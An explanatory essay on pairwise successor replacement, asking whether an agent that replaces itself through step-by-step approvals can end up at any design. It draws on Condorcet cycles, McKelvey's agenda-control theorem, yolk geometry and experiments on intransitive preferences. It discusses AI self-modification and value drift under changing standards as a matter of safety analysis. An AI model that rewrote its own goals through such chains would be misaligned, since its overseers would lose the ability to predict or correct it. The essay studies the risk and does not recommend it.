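# Can an agent that replaces itself by pairwise-approved steps end up anywhere? Order of offers, reachable endpoints and determinate goals

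## What is pairwise successor replacement, and why might the order of offers matter?

An agent is any system that picks actions by some standard of better and worse, whether a person, a committee or a computer program. Some agents can also choose a *successor*, a design that takes their place and makes the decisions from then on. A program with access to its own code could do this by rewriting that code, or by building a second program and handing the work over. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that many AIs would have good reason to refuse both routes, so the problem arises only for an agent that is willing to replace itself.

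Pairwise successor replacement is about the simplest way for an agent to choose its successor. The agent considers one candidate at a time, compares it with the current design, and keeps the one it judges better, which it then compares with the next candidate. A *pairwise approval* is the judgment that a candidate is better than the current design, made by comparing only those two. The agent never compares all the candidates at once, and it need not remember the ones it rejected.

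A chain of such steps may not be safe, even though the agent judges each step to be an improvement. In voting theory, the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that, under broad conditions, a series of majority votes between pairs of policies can lead from any policy to any other. It is much less clear whether a single agent choosing its successors could end up as far from where it started.

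### Where the question comes from

The question matters most for a familiar argument about self-improving AI. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that such systems would clarify their goals and come to represent them as utility functions, which give every outcome a number. In Omohundro's example from *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ever being better off. An AI that could inspect itself would look for loops like this and remove them. Barring it from its own code would do little to prevent this, because it could build a proxy that contains the new design, as Omohundro's *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) points out.

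This pushes self-modification towards consistency, but doesn't yet determine which consistent preferences the agent ends up with. In an example from the discussion under David Krueger's post *Let's talk about “Convergent Rationality”*, an agent has a built-in, unshakeable belief that 51 is prime. If it builds a successor, it has no reason to build in the belief, since it expects any competent reasoner to find the truth about 51 unaided. The successor then finds that 51 is 3 times 17. There is a fact about 51 for the successor to get right, but no such fact about which of the traveller's three preferences to reverse. Reversing any one of them breaks the loop, and the choice determines which city ranks highest.

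Several writers have noticed the gap. *Closest stable alternative preferences*, a 2015 post, describes an agent under pressure to become a maximiser of some utility function, and adds that its preferences alone do not determine how it would do so. *One path to coherence* makes the related point that an agent with thoroughly scrambled preferences could end up as any of a far wider range of coherent designs. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the idea that inconsistent agents have an incentive to reform, but doubts that there is a well-defined right way to do it.

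A year later Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gave an example of a repair that leaves an agent's preferences circular. The agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, and lowers oranges to the level of pears. It now prefers bananas to oranges and values oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, so the loop remains. Grace suspects that changes like this are rarer than ones that help, though she doesn't claim to know.

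Her earlier essay also gives the best reason for thinking that the gap is small. An agent that wavers over whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to end up with an unrelated goal, such as riding a dolphin. That seems right for inconsistencies of degree, where there is a middle value to settle on. It is less reassuring about preference loops, such as one among Memphis, New York and Chicago, because they have no such middle.

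### The smallest example

Omohundro suggested that irrationality in a whole system often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational. For example, suppose an agent judges designs for its successor by speed, accuracy and running cost, and these criteria rank designs A, B and C as follows.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A | B | C |
| Accuracy | B | C | A |
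| Running cost | C | A | B |

The agent approves a candidate when at least two of the three criteria rank it above the current design. Each criterion is consistent on its own, but the approvals form a *cycle* in which A beats B on speed and running cost, B beats C on speed and accuracy, and C beats A on accuracy and running cost. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in the eighteenth century, with voters instead of criteria.

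Now let the agent start as design A and vary only the offers.

- B comes up first, then C. The agent keeps A over B, then replaces A with C. It ends at C.
- C comes up first, then B. The agent replaces A with C, then C with B. It ends at B.
- C comes up, then B, then A. The agent goes from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A.

The first two runs have the same agent, starting point and two candidates, and differ only in the order of the offers. In the second run, the agent approves both steps but finishes with B, a design it would have rejected in a direct comparison with A. In the third run, the agent makes three changes, each an improvement by its own test, and ends up back where it began, having used whatever resources the changes required.

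Reversing any one of this agent's three verdicts would make its comparisons consistent. Reversing the verdict that C beats A gives the order A, B, C, which is the ranking by speed. Reversing the verdict that A beats B gives B, C, A, the ranking by accuracy, and reversing the verdict that B beats C gives C, A, B, the ranking by running cost. Each of these three smallest repairs therefore lets one criterion decide the whole ranking and ignores the other two wherever they disagree with it. The margins don't help to choose among the repairs, since every verdict passes by two to one.

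Four terms help describe longer chains. The *agenda* is the candidates that come up and their order. It may simply be the order in which designs occur to the agent, without an outsider setting it. A *replacement path* is a sequence of designs in which the agent approves each one over the one before it. The path omits rejected offers, so in the first run above the agenda is B, C and the path is A to C. The *reachable set* from a given start contains every design that a replacement path can lead to. From A, it contains all three designs, including A itself, because the path can return there. The *endpoint* is the design in place when replacement stops, either because the offers run out or because the agent approves none of those that remain.

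An endpoint is the design that one particular agenda leads to, and the reachable set contains every design that some agenda could lead to. An agent can stop because it has reached a design it would keep or because the offers have run out. In the example, every design loses to one of the others, so as long as all three keep coming up, the agent stops only when the offers run out.

### When order makes no difference

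Suppose instead that the agent has one consistent ranking, with A above B and B above C. After each offer, the design in place is the highest-ranked one so far, including the design it started with. When the offers end, the agent therefore has the highest-ranked design of all, regardless of the order of the offers.

The outcome still depends on which designs the agent is offered. If this agent starts at C and is offered B but never A, it ends at B. Its reachable set is the starting design plus every design it ranks higher, so an agent that starts near the bottom of its own ranking can reach nearly every design. A large reachable set is therefore not a sign of trouble by itself. A consistent ranking does rule out any path that moves to a lower-ranked design or returns to an earlier one.

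Economists have studied the same procedure without reference to AI. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, call it successive choice: the chooser stores the first option in a "register" and replaces it whenever a later option beats it. Yildiz (2016), in *List-rationalizable choice*, motivates it with a decision maker who has a single memory cell, and compares it to the amendment procedure in legislatures, which also carries the winner of each vote forward to the next. He observes that such a chooser's pairwise choices can form any cycle, since the procedure doesn't require the comparisons to be consistent with each other.

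Rubinstein and Salant also give a test, called partition independence, for telling an orderly chooser from a disorderly one. A chooser passes if choosing from a whole list gives the same result as cutting the list in two, choosing from each part, and then choosing between the two winners. The agent with three criteria fails. Given the list A, C, B, it ends at B. If the list is cut after A, B beats C in the second part, but A then beats B in the final choice. So the agent's final design could depend on whether the candidates were compared with each other before the winner was compared with the current design.

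Rubinstein and Salant proved that the only choosers who pass this test are those who have a single ranking, possibly with ties, and who, within each group of tied options, always take the first or always take the last. Order can therefore matter to them only among options they value equally, and never if the ranking has no ties.

Suppose every comparison has a winner, and the winner does not depend on which of the two designs is already in place. Then the order of offers can affect the endpoint only if some three designs form a cycle, because pairwise verdicts without such a cycle always produce a single ranking. Every larger case of this kind therefore contains a copy of the three-design example.

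The proviso about which design is in place is needed, though. One of Rubinstein and Salant's examples is a chooser that adds a bonus to the option it already holds. Suppose that designs have the values 0, 4 and 6, that the agent starts at 0, and that it switches only to a design that is better by more than 3. If it is offered 4 first, it takes 4 and later turns down 6, but if it is offered 6 first, it takes 6 and keeps it. Order matters here even though there is no cycle. Each replacement raises the value, so the agent can't return to a design it has left, and it never finishes more than 3 below the best design on the agenda. Order can therefore affect where an agent ends up without allowing it to end up anywhere at all, which would require cycles.

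### Whose judgment decides?

So far we have assumed that the three criteria stay the same from one design to the next, but replacement could change them. Under a *fixed standard*, every comparison along the path comes out as the original agent would make it. The agent above might copy its tests for speed, accuracy and running cost into each successor, along with the two-out-of-three rule, so that design C judges the next candidate as A would have. Under a *changing standard*, each successor compares the next candidates by its own values. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes an AI that has an impulse of curiosity but no fondness for that impulse. Such an AI may remove the impulse and rely on explicit calculations of what is worth finding out. Its successor, which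 lacks curiosity, may then approve designs that the curious AI would have turned down.

The first step of a path is the same whether the standard is fixed or changing, since the original agent judges it. This makes some well-known results easy to read too much into. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) concludes that an agent of the kind it models will not choose to modify its utility function. It cites Jürgen Schmidhuber's finding that the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite worthwhile, must use its current utility function to judge any change to that function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) likewise finds that an agent has no reason to change its utility function if it foresees the effects and judges the future by its current one. If no successor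 departs from the original values, the changing standard stays the same as the fixed one. But all these agents start with a single utility function. The agent with three criteria has none, and it could well approve a successor that weighs the criteria differently.

Explaining a cycle of replacements requires different arguments depending on whether the standard of comparison stays fixed or changes with each successor. Under a fixed standard, a cycle has to come from the original agent's own comparisons. Theorems about voting may help explain it, because they too hold preferences constant while the options change. Under a changing standard, a cycle can arise even if every design's ranking is consistent. Suppose that, from best to worst, design A ranks the three designs B, A, C, design B ranks them C, B, A, and design C ranks them A, C, B. Then A hands over to B, B hands over to C, and C hands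 over to A, though A's ranking alone would not have revealed the loop. Predicting such a path requires knowing how values change from each design to the next, which theorems about a constant set of voters leave out. The path could also end at a self-endorsing design, one that by its own values approves no replacement on offer.

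## What did McKelvey prove about majority voting?

The agent with three criteria could cycle, but it had only three designs to choose from, and each was the best of the three by some criterion. Richard McKelvey studied a committee that chooses by majority vote from a whole space of options, and found that cycles there are common and large. A chain of majority votes can even lead to an option that every voter likes less than the starting one.

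Scholars had known of Condorcet's cycle for almost two hundred years by then. Palfrey (2005), in *Richard Drummond McKelvey*, recalls that it remained a curiosity because it seemed unlikely to arise. McKelvey showed that with a rich enough set of options, almost every committee has such cycles.

### Options as points

McKelvey's theorem belongs to the *spatial model* of voting, which treats each option as a point in a space whose dimensions are features that vary by degree. For example, a committee setting a tax rate and a defence budget chooses a point on a plane, with the tax rate along one axis and the budget along the other. Each voter has an *ideal point*, their favourite option, and prefers whichever of two options is nearer to it. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, traces the formal model to the economist Duncan Black, who began publishing on it in 1948.

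When the options lie along a single dimension, majority voting has a stable winner. Suppose five voters have to set a budget, and their ideal figures are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9 million. A budget of 4 million defeats every other, because the voters at 1, 2 and 4 prefer it to any higher figure and the voters at 4, 7 and 9 prefer it to any lower one. This is an example of Black's median voter theorem, which holds for any odd number of voters, provided each voter's approval falls steadily on either side of a single peak.

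If every voter always prefers the budget nearer their own ideal, the median voter also decides all the other contests. For example, a budget of 3 beats a budget of 6 because 3 is nearer to 4, the median voter's ideal. A series of votes can still cross the median, say from 8 to 1, but each winner is nearer to 4 than the one before. The committee therefore chooses as if it had one consistent ranking, and nobody can control it through the order of the offers. With an even number of voters, there may be a short range of unbeaten budgets in the middle instead of a single one.

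### Why a second dimension makes trouble

In two dimensions, an option that takes the median on each axis can still lose a majority vote. Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 have ideal points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The median is 0 on both axes, which gives the option (0, 0). No proposal to change just one coordinate can defeat it, but voters 2 and 3 prefer (0.4, 0.4), and together they outvote voter 1.

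An option that survives every challenge of this kind is an *unbeaten point*. The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 that, when the number of voters is odd and no two share an ideal point, an option is unbeaten only if it meets two conditions. It must be one voter's ideal point, and the other voters must form pairs whose ideal points lie on a straight line through it, on opposite sides. Any proposal that moves the outcome closer to one member of a pair then moves it further from the other. At most half of the paired voters can support the proposal, and the voter in the centre votes against it.

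Five voters at (0, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) meet Plott's condition, so (0, 0) defeats every other point. Voting on this committee is as orderly as in one dimension, because under Plott's condition the majority always prefers whatever the central voter prefers. Miller cites a 1972 theorem by Davis, DeGroot and Hinich for this result.

A small shift in one voter's ideal point can leave no option unbeaten. If the voter at (1, 0) moves to (1, 0.2), the option (−0.01, 0.1) beats (0, 0) by three votes to two. Switching from (0, 0) to that option reduces the squared distance to the outcome from 1.04 to about 1.03 for the voter who moved, from 1 to about 0.99 for the voter at (−1, 0), and from 1 to about 0.81 for the voter at (0, 1). No other option is unbeaten either, because with an odd number of voters such a point has to be some voter's ideal point, and (0, 0) beats the other four.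 Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, shows the same thing with a diagram of five voters, one of whom shifts slightly.

Unbeaten points are somewhat more robust when the number of voters is even. If four voters sit at the corners of a square, the point where the diagonals cross is unbeaten, because changing the outcome takes three of the four votes and any proposal can win over at most one voter from each diagonal. If the corners shift a little, the crossing point shifts with them and is still unbeaten. Schofield (1983), in *Generic Instability of Majority Rule*, found that unbeaten points almost never exist in two or more dimensions if the number of voters is odd, or in three or more if it is even.

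### The theorem and its later versions

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, considered voters who each prefer options closer to their own ideal point in a space of two or more dimensions. He proved that if every option loses a majority vote to some other option, then for any two options x and y, there is a finite sequence from x to y in which each option beats the one before it by majority vote.

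Since x and y can be any two options, another sequence leads back from y to x, so every option belongs to a single cycle. For replacement paths, this means the reachable set from any start is the whole space.

If an unbeaten point exists, majority preference is as consistent as one person's, but if none exists, a path of majority-approved steps leads from any point to any other, however slightly the voters depart from Plott's arrangement. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, describe how political scientists reacted. Some worried that if "anything can happen" under majority rule, there could be no science of politics, a worry Fiorina and Shepsle thought exaggerated. Others, McKelvey among them, advised committee chairs on how to arrange votes to get what they wanted.

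McKelvey later showed, in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), that the result doesn't depend on voters judging options by distance. Voters need only have preferences that vary continuously across the space, with no two voters' preferences coinciding throughout any small region. The conclusion is slightly weaker, since it covers almost all options instead of all of them. The cycle could stop short of the rest of the space only if voters' preferences met extremely restrictive conditions along the cycle's boundary. The theorem also extends beyond simple majority rule to any voting rule under which, however the voters divide into two camps, exactly one camp can decide. One example is a committee with weighted votes and no possibility of a tie.

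Schofield (1978), in *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games*, proved a related theorem that writers often confuse with McKelvey's. It concerns policies that change continuously, with majority support for the change at every moment, whereas McKelvey's paths are made of jumps. Miller explains that a jump can carry the outcome across a line at which the majority behind the change would break up, but a continuous path loses its majority as soon as it reaches that line. In two dimensions, this keeps a continuous path more or less within the area where no change would suit everybody.

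According to Schofield's 1983 paper, with an odd number of voters and three dimensions, the space almost always divides into a finite number of regions, and a continuous path connects any two points in the same region. With four or more dimensions, there is only one region.

Some of this later work contained a mistake. McKelvey and Schofield's *Structural Instability of the Core* (1984) had extended the dimension counts to rules that require more than a simple majority. Banks's *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model* (1995) showed that the proofs behind the counts were wrong and calculated the dimensions that the method supports. Saari then derived exact values. For example, with 35 voters and a threshold of 30 votes, McKelvey and Schofield's formula implies that there is almost never an unbeaten point in 26 dimensions, but Saari found that such points can exist there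 and survive small changes in the voters' preferences. For simple majorities, his figures agree with Schofield's two and three. Saari locates the error in Schofield's 1983 paper and in the published version of the joint one, so the correction doesn't affect McKelvey's theorems of 1976 and 1979. He doesn't mention Schofield's 1978 paper when discussing the error.

### Proof by reflection

The main idea of the proof needs only school geometry. A *median line* is a line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side of it. If an option x lies off a median line, it has a mirror image across that line. A voter whose ideal point is on the line is as far from x as from the image, and a voter on the opposite side of the line from x is nearer to the image.

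Suppose the committee now votes between x and a point y, which lies on the straight line from x to its mirror image, just short of the image. Every voter on or beyond the median line is nearer to y than to x. With an odd number of voters, these voters are a majority, because fewer than half of the ideal points lie on x's side, so y beats x. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) point out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that every other point between x and its mirror image also beats x, while points beyond the image lose to x.

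A web tutorial, *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, describes how someone who wants to change the outcome can make this move. The proposer chooses three of the five voters to win over and draws a line that separates them from the other two and from the current policy. The proposer then offers a point straight across the line that is nearer to the line than the current policy is. All three will vote for it. The proposer can pick a different three for the next vote.

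### A path of four votes

The three voters with ideal points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) illustrate where such a series can lead. Their ideal points form a triangle, so every option loses to some other option. The sides of the triangle, extended in both directions, are median lines. They are the horizontal axis, the vertical axis and the line through (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The sequence starts at (0.3, 0.3), well inside the triangle. The mirror image of this point in the slanting line is (0.7, 0.7), and the first offer is just short of it, at (0.69, 0.69). Each later offer falls just short of the mirror image of the one before it, using the horizontal axis for the second offer, the vertical axis for the third and the slanting line again for the fourth. The table gives the squared distance from each option to each voter's ideal point. Voters prefer smaller distances, and squaring them doesn't change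 which of two options is nearer.

| Vote | Winning option | Voter 1 at (0, 0) | Voter 2 at (1, 0) | Voter 3 at (0, 1) | Voters in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.1800 | 0.5800 | 0.5800 | |
| 1 | (0.69, 0.69) | 0.9522 | 0.5722 | 0.5722 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | (0.69, −0.68) | 0.9385 | 0.5585 | 3.2985 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | (−0.68, −0.68) | 0.9248 | 3.2848 | 3.2848 | 1 and 3 |
| 4 | (1.67, 1.67) | 5.5778 | 3.2378 | 3.2378 | 2 and 3 |

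Each vote passes by two to one, yet all three voters prefer the start to the end. Voter 1's squared distance rises from 0.18 to about 5.58, and each of the other two voters' squared distances rises from 0.58 to about 3.24.

The columns show that voters on the winning side gain almost nothing, because the new option is nearly the mirror image of the old one across a line through their ideal points. The voter on the losing side can lose a great deal. Voter 2 gains about 0.02 in total from winning the first two votes, then loses the third and is worse off by more than 2.7. Every voter loses at some point, and the small gains don't come close to making up for it.

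Economists call an option *Pareto dominated* if some other option is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. McKelvey noted in his 1979 paper that agendas can lead even to Pareto dominated options. The cycle among designs A, B and C could not have included one, because each design ranked first on one criterion. If somebody now proposes (0.3, 0.3) again, the committee will adopt it unanimously, and the five options will form a complete cycle.

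### Reaching a chosen target

The theorem guarantees a path to any option, so the proposer must be able to do more than make things worse. The proposer first moves the outcome so far away that a majority prefers the target to it, and then offers the target.

In the example, the last three moves can be repeated indefinitely. From (1.67, 1.67) they lead to (1.67, −1.66), then to (−1.66, −1.66), then to (2.65, 2.65). Each round of three votes adds 0.98 to both coordinates. Eventually, wherever the target is, every voter will be closer to it than to the current option, so the target will win unanimously.

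Usually the proposer can stop earlier, since a proposal needs the support of only two voters. Suppose the target is (−1, −1). Its squared distances from the three voters are 2, 5 and 5. It would lose to (1.67, 1.67), because voters 2 and 3 would vote against it. One more outward step, to (1.67, −1.66), raises voter 3's squared distance to about 9.86 and leaves voter 1's at about 5.54. Voters 1 and 3 now prefer the target, so the committee adopts it. The committee has moved in six votes from (0.3, 0.3) to (−1, −1), another option that all three voters like less than the start.

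Outward movement of this kind is possible on any committee with an odd number of voters and no unbeaten point. Let c be the centre of the *yolk*, the smallest circle that meets every median line. The yolk's size also determines how far out a single vote can take the committee. In two dimensions, at least three median lines are tangent to the yolk and enclose it. Wherever x lies, going from c to x means moving away from at least one of these lines or parallel to it. So x is on the same side of that line as c, and at least as far from it.

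Now reflect x in that line. Since c and x are on the same side of the line, the mirror image is further from c than x is. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from c grows by four times the product of the distances from x and c to the line. Both distances are at least r, the radius of the yolk, so the squared distance grows by at least 4r². Stopping just short of the mirror image reduces this gain, but the proposer can make the reduction as small as they like. Each vote can therefore increase the squared distance by at least some fixed positive amount, so enough votes will carry the outcome past any given distance.

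McKelvey's proof is constructive, so it shows how to build the path as well as proving that one exists. Palfrey calls it a recipe that a clever agenda setter could use to manipulate any committee in any desired way. He says the method was typical of McKelvey, who thought about problems in detail, step by step. McKelvey published general methods for constructing such paths in 1983.

### What has to be true of the votes

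Feld and colleagues list several conditions that this picture of an all-powerful agenda setter depends on, and credit McKelvey with recognising most of them himself. The following list combines those conditions with the proof's assumptions about preferences.

- Voters take one comparison at a time and vote sincerely, which means that they support whichever of the two options they prefer. In the example, voters 2 and 3 approve the first step although it opens the way to (1.67, 1.67), which both of them like less than the start. Voters with foresight might refuse.
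- The proposer can make as many offers as it takes, and each offer can be as far from the last as the proposer likes. The path above crosses the plane at every vote, and it soon leaves the triangle in which all three ideal points lie. A rule that confined proposals to the triangle, or to small changes, would forbid it.
- Voters notice tiny improvements and act on them. In the first vote, voters 2 and 3 each get an outcome that is nearer by about 0.005. The proposer could offer something closer to hand, such as (0.65, 0.65), which would give them a clearer gain but move the outcome less far. Feld and colleagues expect the limits on an agenda setter to be significantly tighter if voters won't support proposals that they only just prefer.
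- The option in place at the start enters the voting first. Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally puts it last, so that whatever survives the earlier votes still has to beat it. In that case (1.67, 1.67) would lose the final vote to (0.3, 0.3) by three to none.
- The voters' preferences stay the same from the first vote to the last. No voter's ideal point moves because of what the committee has adopted, which makes this a theorem about a fixed standard.

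To steer the committee, the proposer also has to know every voter's preferences, which in the example means the three ideal points. A proposer who wrongly placed voter 2 at (0.9, 0) would expect that voter to reject (0.69, 0.69), and so might never make the first offer, although it would have won. The path exists whether or not anybody knows the ideal points. McKelvey's theorem therefore establishes which options a series of votes could reach even without an agenda setter, but it gives no reason to expect that offers arriving by chance would follow a path to any particular option.

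## When does the theorem apply to a single agent choosing its successor?

McKelvey's proof doesn't require the voters to be separate people. It requires several ideal points, a preference for whatever lies nearer to each of them, and a count of votes, and a single agent could have all three. But many agents don't, and some agents with preference cycles can't move far by following them.

### The agent as a committee

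When the theorem is applied to a single agent, the axes of the space are features of a design that vary by degree, such as how much memory it uses and how long it checks its work. The agent's criteria, such as speed, accuracy and running cost, replace the voters, and each is best met by some combination of memory and checking.

Feld and Grofman (1990), in *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences*, proposed this as a model of how people choose. In their model, the chooser has a favourite point on every line across a plane of options. For any set of parallel lines, these points all fall on one line at right angles to the set, called a preference line. There is one preference line for every direction. The smallest circle that touches all the preference lines is the chooser's *shell*. Someone with a single ideal point has a shell of radius zero, because every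 preference line passes through that point. For a chooser who counts votes among an odd number of ideal points, the preference lines are the median lines and the shell is the yolk.

If the shell has radius r, the agent always rejects an option that is more than 2r further from the shell's centre than the alternative. To see why, suppose the agent prefers y to x. Then every point on the preference line perpendicular to the line through x and y is closer to y than to x. The preference line also touches the shell, so some point p on it lies within r of the centre. The distance from the centre to y is at most r plus the distance from p to y, which is less than r plus the distance from p to x. The distance from p to x is at most r plus the distance from the centre to x, so y is less than 2r further from the centre than x is.

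An agent could have three criteria with ideal points at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), like the three voters who went from (0.3, 0.3) to (1.67, 1.67) in four votes. Its shell has a radius of about 0.29 and is centred near (0.29, 0.29), so no single replacement can take it more than about 0.59 further from the centre. The largest increase in any of the four votes was about 0.57, but together they added about 1.94 to the distance from the centre.

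Feld and Grofman also worked out where a cycle of three options can occur. The circle through all three options must have its centre less than r/sin(α/2) from the centre of the shell, where α is the smallest angle of the triangle that the options form. For an equilateral triangle the limit is 2r, so this agent can't have a cycle among three designs evenly spaced on a circle around (2, 2), which is about 2.4 from the centre of the shell. Three designs on such a circle could form a cycle only if their triangle had an angle of less than about 14 degrees.

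They concluded that some cycles should be very rare or effectively impossible. They compare this to tennis rankings, where nobody expects the top player to beat the fiftieth, the fiftieth to beat the hundredth, and the hundredth to beat the top player. This is reassuring if the agent only ever sees a few designs, but less so if it follows a long replacement path, because many steps that each stay within the limit can add up.

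### Do individual people have cycles?

The best-known test of the committee model on people is an experiment by the mathematician Kenneth May. May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that circular preferences are to be expected when people judge by many criteria. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) describe his experiment in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* He had 62 college students choose between hypothetical marriage partners. A was very intelligent, plain and well off. B was intelligent, very good looking and poor. C was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich.

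Seventeen students chose in a circle, all preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Counting criteria produces this cycle, because each winner is ahead on two of the three. The direction of the circles is stronger evidence than their number. If students answered at random, a quarter would choose in a circle, but about as many circles would go in the other direction, and none did. The other 45 students had consistent rankings, and 21 of them ranked the candidates by intelligence alone. The experiment was informal and the choices had no consequences for the students, so it is better evidence that some people count criteria than of how many do.

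Cycles can also come from ignoring small differences. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, offered students gambles in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in four steps while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. He expected some students to choose the larger prize when two gambles were adjacent in this series, and the better odds when they were far apart. Eight of 18 students seemed to choose this way in a preliminary session, and each of the eight then made every comparison 20 times. For five of them, Tversky rejected the hypothesis that their majority choices contained no cycles.

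Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute this reading. They imagine a professor who always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to her classroom. She teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and ranks three meeting places accordingly:

- On Mondays, A is closest, then B, then C.
- On Wednesdays, B is closest, then C, then A.
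- On Fridays, C is closest, then A, then B.

Over many weeks she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, though her ranking is consistent on any given day.

Regenwetter and his co-authors therefore tested whether a person's choices could come from a changing mixture of consistent rankings. Such a mixture rules out some patterns. For example, somebody who picks A over B 90% of the time, and B over C 90% of the time, must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Only one of Tversky's eight students departed significantly from what a mixture allows. In a new experiment with 18 unscreened participants, again only one did.

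Even on this explanation, a chain of replacements could go in a circle. An agent whose ranking shifted like the professor's could replace A with C on a Friday, C with B on a Wednesday and B with A on a Monday, though its preferences were never circular at any one time. McKelvey's theorem wouldn't apply to this agent, because the theorem requires a fixed standard.

More recent work uses response times to tell real cycles from noise. People tend to decide slowly, and make most of their mistakes, when two options are nearly equally good. So if mistakes caused the apparent cycles, most cycles should include a slow choice. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, found that, in two existing datasets, on average 54% of the apparent cycles in one and 90% in the other consisted entirely of fast choices. Using a stricter test based on the full distribution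 of response times, they conclude that a substantial share of the cycles are real, and that neither noise nor shifting rankings can explain them.

In the most common cycles in the data, people repeatedly gave up a little money for slightly better odds, then accepted much worse odds for a much larger prize, which took them back to where they started. An agent that improves itself by small changes would face many small trade-offs like these.

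How often people's preferences form cycles seems to depend a good deal on the options. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to elicit cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, tailored their tests to each participant and still found very little evidence of cycles. Some people seem to have cyclic preferences under some conditions, so the committee model is reasonable for some choosers. But an artificial agent need not compare options as people do, so language models should be tested separately.

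### Votes or scores?

Whether an agent can have cycles depends mainly on how it combines its criteria. Suppose it scores designs A, B and C as follows. Higher is better, so a high score for running cost means the design is cheap to run.

| Design | Speed | Accuracy | Running cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| B | 16 | 25 | 5 | 46 |
| C | 5 | 15 | 25 | 45 |

Counting the criteria each option wins gives the familiar cycle, in which C beats A. Adding up the scores gives the order A, B, C. C is ahead of A by 10 points on accuracy and 10 on running cost, but 22 points behind on speed, and counting criteria doesn't reflect the size of that loss.

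Giving the criteria unequal weights can change the order but can't create a cycle. If accuracy counts double, the totals become 52, 71 and 60, and the order is B, C, A. With any weights, each design has a single total, so if B's total is higher than A's and C's is higher than B's, then C's is higher than A's. As Tversky points out, the same holds for any rule that gives each option a score of its own, whether or not the score is a sum.

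Suppose an agent weighs those three ideal points by minimising the total squared distance to them. It would also have refused the first step on the path of four votes, because the total rises from 1.34 at (0.3, 0.3) to about 2.10 at the first offer, (0.69, 0.69). The agent behaves as if it had a single ideal point at the average of the three, (1/3, 1/3).

A large family of rules lies between votes and sums. These rules compare two designs one criterion at a time, turn each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and add these up. Tversky proved that with three or more criteria, such a rule is free of cycles only if the advantage is always proportional to the difference. For example, an agent might give large differences less than proportional weight by using their square roots. In comparing C with A, it would add about 3.2 for C's accuracy and 3.2 for its running cost, and subtract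 about 4.7 for its speed, so C would beat A. Since A still beats B and B still beats C, the agent has a cycle again, even though it takes the size of differences into account.

The condition that probably most limits the theorem's reach is that the agent must count votes rather than add up scores. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe someone who knows nothing about computers and buys one on the advice of several consumer guides. If the guides provide only rankings, following the majority is a natural choice. An agent might be in the same position if it relied on several evaluators whose verdicts had no common unit. Where it does have usable scores, the case for counting is weak, since criteria such as speed and accuracy lack the claim to equal votes that people may have. Bar-Hillel and Margalit add that people who discover they are in a cycle and want to get out are more inclined to weigh one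 criterion against another.

Even among agents that count votes, whether McKelvey's later theorem applies depends on the number of criteria and how many votes each one has. With two criteria and one vote each, a majority requires both, so every replacement improves on both and there can be no cycle. With three or more, the theorem requires that no criterion have a majority of the votes by itself. If speed has four votes, accuracy two and running cost one, the agent chooses by speed alone. If they have three, two and two, any two criteria can outvote the third, and the theorem applies. Rules that require a larger majority, or unanimity, behave differently.

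An agent with only two criteria can have cyclic preferences if it ignores small differences, as Tversky's students did. Suppose it chooses the more accurate of two designs unless the gap is less than three percentage points, in which case it chooses the cheaper one. Its three options are 90%, 92% and 94% accurate, and the more accurate ones cost more. It prefers the 90% design to the 92% design and the 92% design to the 94% design, but the 94% design to the 90% design. McKelvey's theorem doesn't cover this agent, so the cycle isn't evidence that it could reach designs outside the cycle.

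### What the designs must be like

The criteria must disagree along at least two dimensions, so differing only over how cautious a design should be isn't enough. Their ideal points also must not be balanced around a central one, as in Plott's arrangement. Chance would almost never produce that arrangement, but a programmer might, by making one criterion a compromise between the others.

McKelvey also assumed that options vary continuously. Memory and checking time nearly do, but many features of a program are either present or absent. Gaps between the available designs can remove the cycles. For example, if both features take only whole-number values, the agent with ideal points at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) has an unbeaten design at (0, 0). To beat it, a candidate would have to be nearer than (0, 0) to both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and no whole-number design is.

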